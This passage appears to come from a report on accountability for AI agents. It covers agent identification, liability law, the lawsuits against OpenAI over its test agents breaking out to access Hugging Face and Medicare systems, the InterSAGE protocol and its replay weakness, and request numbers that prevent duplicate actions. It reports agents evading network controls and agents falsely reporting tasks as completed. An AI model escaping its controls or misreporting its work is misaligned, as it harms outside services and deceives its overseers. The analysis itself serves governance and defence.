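Most of the mechanisms for identifying agents would have made no difference at Hugging Face. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests, but an agent that has left its test environment has no reason to do so. An ownership record under DNSid helps a service only if it knows which agent to look up. A delegation chain would have shown that nobody authorised the agents to access Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face already knew. If an agent uses someone else's credential, the log can mislead investigators by pointing to an innocent person.

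The agents left behind a clue, the name of OpenAI's machine. But a machine's name is weak evidence, since an attacker may have taken over that machine too. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking whether it was one of the victims.

Better records at OpenAI would have helped more. If it had kept a searchable list of every outside system that its test agents contacted, someone could have looked up Hugging Face on the day of the announcement and saved up to four days. AUDIT calls for records of this kind, but its trace IDs have to travel with each request, and an agent that isn't following its instructions might drop them. Network equipment can record the contacts without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent's traffic passes through it. These agents had got around controls meant to keep them off the Internet, so even that list might have had gaps.

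Signing by the operator has the same limit. Under the IETF draft on agent authentication, the program around the model signs whatever requests the model makes, which helps attribution because a misbehaving agent's requests would be signed too. If OpenAI had signed all its research agents' web requests this way, and the agent had used no other route, the Medicare portal's logs would have contained OpenAI's name from the first visit, but someone at Services Australia would still have needed a reason to look at them.

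Closer monitoring by OpenAI would probably have saved the most time in the Medicare incident. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests. As a result, it alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the 83 days in the Medicare incident, though it is only one case, described by the company responsible.

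A legal deadline would address the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, which monitoring does not. Under European data protection law, an organisation that decides how to process personal data must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), is written for organisations that process personal data, so responsibility starts with them and not with the agent. But the 72-hour rule covers only personal data, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed personal data in Medicare. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

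Shambaugh's case needed a different remedy because the operator was a private person who could stay silent. The voluntary IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would not have helped. A registry that checked the operator's identity and held his name in escrow, as the August workshop suggested, could have identified him within days. GitHub would have had to require this registration when he opened the agent's account. The blog was also on GitHub's web-hosting service, so the requirement would have covered the post as well as the code.

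### Refusing agents that do not identify themselves

An agent acting outside its instructions has no need to present a credential if services treat it just as well without one. If hotels, code libraries and government portals turned away unidentified agents, it would have to give its operator's name or be refused service. Operators would then have a reason to register their agents, and investigators would know the operator's name from the start in most cases.

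Refusing unidentified agents would reduce the number of places where they can open accounts, store files or publish posts in the course of doing harm. It would also make unidentified activity easier to spot in the logs. It would not keep out an intruder, because someone who breaks into a system bypasses the identity check.

The harm falls mainly on people, whose ordinary browsers don't sign requests either. Suppose a public statistics portal has 10,000 visits a day, 100 of them from agents that pose as people. A detector that catches 90% of those agents and mistakes 2% of people for agents would turn away 90 agents and 198 people. The portal could avoid these errors by asking every visitor to prove who they are, but then nobody could read public statistics anonymously.

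Services could instead leave reading open and require identification for uploading files, creating accounts or spending money. This seems the better compromise. It would have covered Shambaugh's case but not Medicare's, where the agent was supposed to be doing research.

There is also disagreement about who should pay for protection. Kwon suggested to the inquiry that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, since other people might misuse agents on purpose. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues instead that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Websites need defences against criminals anyway, but that does not excuse a company whose own tests cause damage.

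### Agency law and the Air Canada chatbot

Once investigators have found the operator, a court or tribunal has to decide whether the operator must pay. In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards.

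Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one page of the site against another.

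The decision's reasoning extends easily to agents that act, although the decision binds no other court and the chatbot only gave information. Unless a state gives agents a legal identity, someone else has to be responsible for what they do, and the natural candidate is the company that offered the agent to customers.

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal granted, which for the Lisbon trip was spending up to $1,200. Apparent authority exists when the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe that the agent may do more. If the traveller had let her assistant make $2,000 bookings with the same seller before, she might have to honour the $1,900 package and then pursue the company that provides the assistant for the difference. A signed limit that reaches the seller protects her, because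 the seller can no longer claim to have believed the limit was higher.

Courts have traditionally required an agent in this legal sense to be a person, and have treated software as a tool. However, a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms.

The choice between "tool" and "agent" matters most when the software acts against its instructions. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but not for everything they do for their own purposes. An operator could use the same distinction to deny responsibility for an agent that did so. Treating the agent as a tool rules out that argument, which is better for victims.

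### Negligence and product liability

A victim without a contract will usually have to show negligence. This means that the operator owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused damage. A well-known American test, from a 1947 case about a barge, finds a failure of care when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing a risky test costs $1 million and that, without a pause, there is a 5% chance of $50 million in damage to outsiders. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so the company should pause. Courts rarely have such neat figures, but the test shows why warnings matter, since each one raises the value of *P* that a careful company would use.

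Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has also called the incident "unprecedented", while California, in its complaint, calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be true, because a careful company might have expected such an accident even though it had never happened before. After July 2026, AI developers will find it hard to claim that a similar incident surprised them.

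Damage may be harder to prove than carelessness. Courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. Much of the harm from such attacks is staff time, and the Medicare incident may have caused little other harm.

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. The European Union's revised product liability directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help Hugging Face, which is a company, or the traveller, who has only lost money. It is also hard to apply to a test model that nobody has put on the market, and OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The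 European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

### How users and providers blame each other

When an agent does damage, its user can blame the provider for building a faulty product, and the provider can blame the user for giving a careless instruction or ignoring a warning. Providers' terms of service often make the user responsible for what the agent does. These terms may settle the dispute between user and provider, but they do not generally bind a victim who never agreed to them.

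The August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity could help providers, because the court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The operator in Shambaugh's case could have argued the opposite, blaming the models, although he had chosen them, set up the agent and left it alone. Shambaugh would first have needed the operator's name, perhaps by asking a court to order GitHub or the model providers to hand over account details.

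A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else, which means an agent's users and providers may still blame each other.

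OpenAI developed the models used in the Hugging Face attack, ran the agents and set their task, so it was developer, operator and principal at once and cannot blame a customer. Air Canada likewise ran the chatbot that represented it. These are easy cases, and a court could not use either to decide how to divide $700 among a traveller, an assistant company, a model developer and a booking company. Evidence about who gave which instruction will matter much more in that kind of dispute.

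### The suits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits in California test whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the July attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first on 29 September 2026. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and that dealing with the incident diverted the group's work and resources. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI considers the suit without merit.

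LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". It has to allege something like this because hacking laws usually punish only intentional access. The same problem arises in Britain. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts whether the country's 1990 computer misuse law covers a company that carelessly or recklessly releases a harmful system.

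California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided that problem when he sued on 16 November under the state's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, a claim about conduct that harms a whole community. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

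Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A company that expects a lawsuit has another reason to delay. In September, OpenAI published a framework in which it promises to lean towards disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain, but it can change the framework at any time.

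The attorney general asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, less than the company said it was spending each day to review its old records. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also asks the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to test its models safely.

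## InterSAGE and other layered designs for agents

To identify an agent's owner, limit what the agent may do and keep evidence of its actions, a booking company would so far have to combine several unrelated systems, perhaps DNSid, the Agent Identity Protocol and AUDIT. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these functions into one set of protocols with four layers. It works alongside MCP and A2A, whose messages would carry its credentials.

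### Identity cards and discovery

Layer 0 gives every agent an Agent Identity Card, a credential issued by a Global Agent Registry. The card ties the agent to its developer, a hash of its code, the person who operates it, and the customer account and environment in which it runs. In simplified form,

card = Sign(*sk* of the registry, [agent's identifier, agent's *pk*, S_max])

where S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. A separate program called a kernel holds the agent's secret key and signs on its behalf, so a hijacked model never sees the key.

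With all four ties, someone who steals the operator's login still can't pass off different code as the developer's. Zou and colleagues describe each tie as independently signed, but the formula contains only the registry's signature, and the registry simply records where the agent runs. A relying party therefore depends on how carefully the registry checked. The card also omits the principal, so if the traveller uses a company's assistant, the card identifies someone at the company rather than her.

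Layer 1 covers discovery. An agent must back each skill or tool it advertises with a credential from whoever distributes the skill or runs the tool. Before dealing with the agent, others check that the issuer's signature is valid, the credential names this agent, the permissions it needs fall within S_max, and nobody has revoked the credential. A fraudster who copied the booking agent's credential for a hotel's reservation system would fail the second check. The credential shows only that the booking agent is allowed to use the system, and is not evidence of how well it does so.

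### Permissions and signed traces

In layer 2, the two agents' kernels look up each other's cards and exchange signed random numbers. They then work out what the agents may do together:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

Suppose the assistant and the booking agent may both search and book, but only the assistant may send email and only the booking agent may issue refunds. If the booking company's policy allows new partners only to search, the session covers only searching. If an employee mistakenly changes the policy to allow everything, the session still covers no more than searching and booking. This is a strength, because a single mistake in a policy can't widen an agent's authority.

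But the rule also seems to stop an agent from hiring another to do something it isn't permitted to do itself, which is a common reason for hiring. The assistant couldn't request a refund unless it had permission to issue refunds. Developers might respond by giving every agent broad permissions, which would defeat the rule's purpose. The rule compares kinds of action, not amounts. The session's payment terms could include the traveller's $1,200 limit, but the formula doesn't enforce it.

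An agent can create a child agent with the same permissions or fewer, as in the Agent Identity Protocol. Revoking the parent's card invalidates the cards of all its descendants.

In layer 3, for each action, the kernel signs a trace entry containing the action's details, its result, the time and a hash of the previous entry. The kernel also records how much the agent uses its language model and which agents delegated the work, so a company can trace the cost back to an operator.

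A hijacked model can't alter an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes. But the company that runs the kernel might be able to recompute and re-sign every later hash, unless someone outside the company has kept an earlier hash. Zou and colleagues suggest sending hashes to a public timestamping service, but only as an option.

### A security analysis without tests

The security analysis assumes an attacker who controls the network and the agent's program, but not its kernel or the registry. Zou and colleagues consider four failures: a policy that allows every tool, a stolen operator login, a child agent that asks for more access than its parent has, and an attempt to rewrite old logs. They conclude that InterSAGE withstands all but the stolen login, and that the damage from that is limited. They also find no rival design, among those they examined, that covers everything InterSAGE does,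 though they, like Prakash, chose which features to compare.

The InterSAGE paper claims to "prove" these properties, but it gives informal arguments and leaves formal verification for later. Formal verification would probably have exposed a weakness in layer 2. In an ordinary challenge, each side signs a random number chosen by the other, which proves that the signature is new. In InterSAGE's published steps, each kernel signs a number it chose itself. An attacker who recorded an earlier exchange could therefore replay the booking agent's number and signature to the assistant and pose as the booking agent. The session's shared secret wouldn't prevent this, because it is a hash of the two numbers and two signatures, all of which the attacker would have. The numbers are supposed to expire after 60 seconds, but the steps don't include a signed time that would let the assistant recognise an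 old one.

The paper reports no test set-up, speed measurements or trial attacks. It acknowledges that two agents that connect directly need at least two separate registry lookups. Kernels could store cards to save time, but might then accept a revoked card until notified of the revocation. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows up with a design for the kernel, which would control an agent's access to its model, tools and memory.

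InterSAGE also doesn't address prompt injection that makes an agent misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

### Layers for messages and shared meaning

Other layered designs focus on whether agents understand each other. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes two layers above HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which it calls layer 7. Layer 8 standardises the form of a message, including who sent it and whether it is a request, a proposal or a refusal. Layer 9 covers what the message means.

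Two agents agree on a set of definitions for their subject before they start work. The definitions for travel might require every flight request to include an origin, a destination airport and a date. If a user asks to fly to New York, layer 9 detects that the city has several airports and sends back a question so that the receiving agent doesn't have to guess.

The four Cisco researchers tested this on about 2,000 general questions and 330 flight bookings. They compared making the model guess, letting it ask for clarification in its own words, and using layer 9. The table shows how often each method answered ambiguous requests correctly.

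| Method | Questions, Claude Sonnet | Questions, Gemma | Flights, Claude Sonnet | Flights, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 35% | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Ask freely | 44% | 28% | 67% | 75% |
| Layer 9 | 52% | 38% | 72% | 88% |

They then repeated the test with Claude Sonnet but withheld the list of possible meanings. Accuracy fell from 51% to 35% on a sample of the general questions but stayed at 72% on ambiguous flight bookings. The model could detect that a customer had not named an airline without a list of airlines, but it needed the list of meanings to recognise that a question had more than one. A common layer can therefore require agents to fill in missing details, but experts in each subject still have to supply the definitions.

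The simulated user always answered correctly, and Fleming and colleagues ran each test only once. They deliberately left out security. Layer 9 would also miss some misunderstandings, such as the one about the airport hotel called "Lisbon Centre", because the name is a clear entry in a form.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 protocols using three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer gives them a common format, and the semantic layer ensures that both sides understand them in the same way. It finds that most protocols handle the first two increasingly well but provide little support for the third, so developers have to use prompts and custom code to establish shared meaning.

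The table compares where these designs and the Internet's own protocols place five functions.

| Function | TCP/IP | InterSAGE | Layers 8 and 9 | Three-layer view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | IP | Existing protocols | HTTP and the layers below it | Communication layer |
| Reliability | TCP | Existing protocols | HTTP and the layers below it | Communication layer, which also drops duplicates |
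| Meaning | Applications | Search labels only | Layer 9 | Semantic layer |
| Authority | None | Layers 0 and 2 | None | Upper layers |
| Accountability | None | Layer 3 | None | No layer of its own |

InterSAGE and the Cisco design could be combined, since each covers what the other leaves out.

### A lost reply and two hotel rooms

All these designs build on the idea that each layer can do its job without knowing about the others. TCP could add reliability to IP in this way partly because lost data is easy to detect from gaps in the numbering and safe to send again. An agent's mistakes are not as easy to detect, and its actions are not as safe to repeat. For example, a booking for the wrong hotel produces the same confirmation as one for the right hotel.

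Repeating an action can also do harm, such as paying twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose, among other safeguards, checking whether an action took effect before repeating it, but this doesn't always help. Suppose the assistant orders a $1,150 stay and the booking company's system is slow:

1. At 12:00:00 the assistant sends the order.
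2. At 12:00:30 it gives up waiting for a reply.
3. At 12:00:40 it checks the traveller's bookings and finds none.
4. At 12:00:45 it sends the order again, and the company confirms the booking.
5. At 12:01:30 the company's system finishes processing the first order.

The traveller now has two rooms and a bill for $2,300, even though the assistant checked before it tried again.

If the assistant had put the same unique request number, such as 7F3A, on both orders, the company would have recorded it at 12:00:45. When the first order came up at 12:01:30, the system would have recognised the number and returned the existing booking. The traveller would have one room and a bill for $1,150. As long as the company acts on each number only once,

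number of bookings ≤ number of different request numbers

however often the assistant retries.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't solve this problem. An agent can't tell an order that vanished from one that is slow until the slow order goes through. An agent that always completes the job when the order has vanished must eventually send it again, so it will also resend a slow order, and buy twice if the delay is long enough. Without request numbers, the agent can avoid this only by knowing the longest possible delay and waiting that long before checking.

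Li also tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. The six strongest models repeated an action in just 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, because they checked first, but in 56% when the original request was still in progress. In a further test, Li ran four models under the services' usual rules, where few actions accepted a request number, and under rules where every action that could cause a duplicate accepted one.

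| What went wrong | Duplicates, usual rules | Duplicates, numbers always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The server reported an error but had acted | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the request number off its first attempt or changed it on the second. Waiting was a poor substitute for request numbers when delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours. Agents that waited up to an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84% of runs, but took about 50 minutes per task. When software attached request numbers automatically, agents succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half per task.

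The services were simulated, so real duplicate rates will differ. Even so, in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which should worry anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

TCP's numbers belong to one connection, whereas a request number has to outlast the connection and pass to any backup agent that takes over the job. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs as

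*k* = H(agent, type of action, details, time period)

If a backup agent computed its own number, it would get a different one because its name is different, and the company would make a second booking. If the traveller wanted two identical rooms and the assistant ordered them separately within one time period, the formula would give both orders the same number, and the company would treat the second as a repeat. Software can compare the numbers, but somebody who knows the task must decide which orders should share one.

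### When the two ends disagree

A receipt for an agent's purchase needs to be signed and kept because it may be needed as evidence in court, even if the company that issued it now regrets doing so. A TCP acknowledgement doesn't need to be signed or kept, because both parties to the connection want the transfer to succeed.

InterSAGE's traces only partly meet that need. Each company's kernel signs its own account of events, so two traces could conflict, as the companies' records did in the AUDIT example, unless both companies had signed the same request before work began. A2A also makes evidence harder to gather, because agents need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this protects each company's independence but makes liability harder to determine.

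Under the end-to-end argument, whoever can tell whether the job was done properly would make the final check. For the Lisbon trip, that is the traveller rather than either agent. But her word isn't conclusive either, since she may have changed her mind.

Reliability was also easier to add than accountability will be. Two computers could start using TCP whenever their owners liked, and both benefited immediately. An identity layer does little for a booking company until many of its customers' agents use it. So the Internet's example supports keeping accountability out of the software that delivers messages, but gives little reason to expect the agents at each end to provide it themselves.

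### What a common layer can do

A common layer can handle any function that works the same way whether an agent is booking a room or updating a database. Signatures, receipts, revocation notices and log proofs can all have standard formats. Request numbers also belong in this layer. MCP already lets a service declare that repeating an action is harmless, but only as a hint, and Li recommends a standard field for the request number.

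Even with these functions, the people involved still have to make some decisions, such as how recent a seller's revocation information must be and who may read a log.

Whether an action matched the principal's intent depends on the task. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues have to write a separate test of success for each job. For an invoice, it isn't enough that a record exists, because the invoice number and amount must also be right. A test for the Lisbon trip might be

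success = room booked ∧ nights = 3 ∧ total ≤ $1,200 ∧ hotel in the centre

Software can check the first three conditions against the booking, but someone has to decide where the centre of Lisbon ends to check the fourth. The traveller may also care about something she never mentioned, such as a lift. A common layer could still help by carrying her signed test to the seller before the purchase. This would prevent arguments about what she had asked for, but she could still have chosen the wrong conditions.

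### One shared layer or several

A shared layer would spare a small hotel from supporting a dozen identity schemes. A revocation notice could reach every service in the same form, and an investigator could read the records of companies that had never worked together. Fleming and colleagues argue for acting early so that agents do not repeat the history of HTTP, which began as an improvised solution and took about two decades of additions to become a solid foundation. Xiong and colleagues welcome the Agentic AI Foundation's early role in governing protocols, because companies could otherwise end up with incompatible systems.

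Earlier agent languages show the risk of standardising too much. FIPA-ACL, a standard from around 2000, let agents label the vocabulary they were using but offered no way to reconcile two different vocabularies. Fleming and colleagues blame its failure on this gap and on the burden of its formal definitions. Yuan and colleagues describe the older languages as often too rigid for open-ended use. A standard for accountability could also prove too rigid if it fixed today's idea of an agent's permissions before courts had decided what evidence they need or engineers had tested a system like InterSAGE.

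A single registry would also have a great deal of power. It could learn from lookups which agents deal with each other, and it could shut a company out of the market by revoking its agents' cards. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a break-in would be catastrophic. If a million agents each started 100 sessions a day and needed two lookups per session, the registry would receive about 2,300 requests a second. Zou and colleagues allow for several registries that recognise one another, but haven't worked out how the registries would do this.

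The best compromise is probably to standardise the formats for signatures, receipts, revocation notices and request numbers, and let several registries compete to issue identities. Web certificates already work like this, since browsers accept them from many companies. The drawback is that a mistake at any one of ten registries can fool a hotel that accepts cards from all of them.
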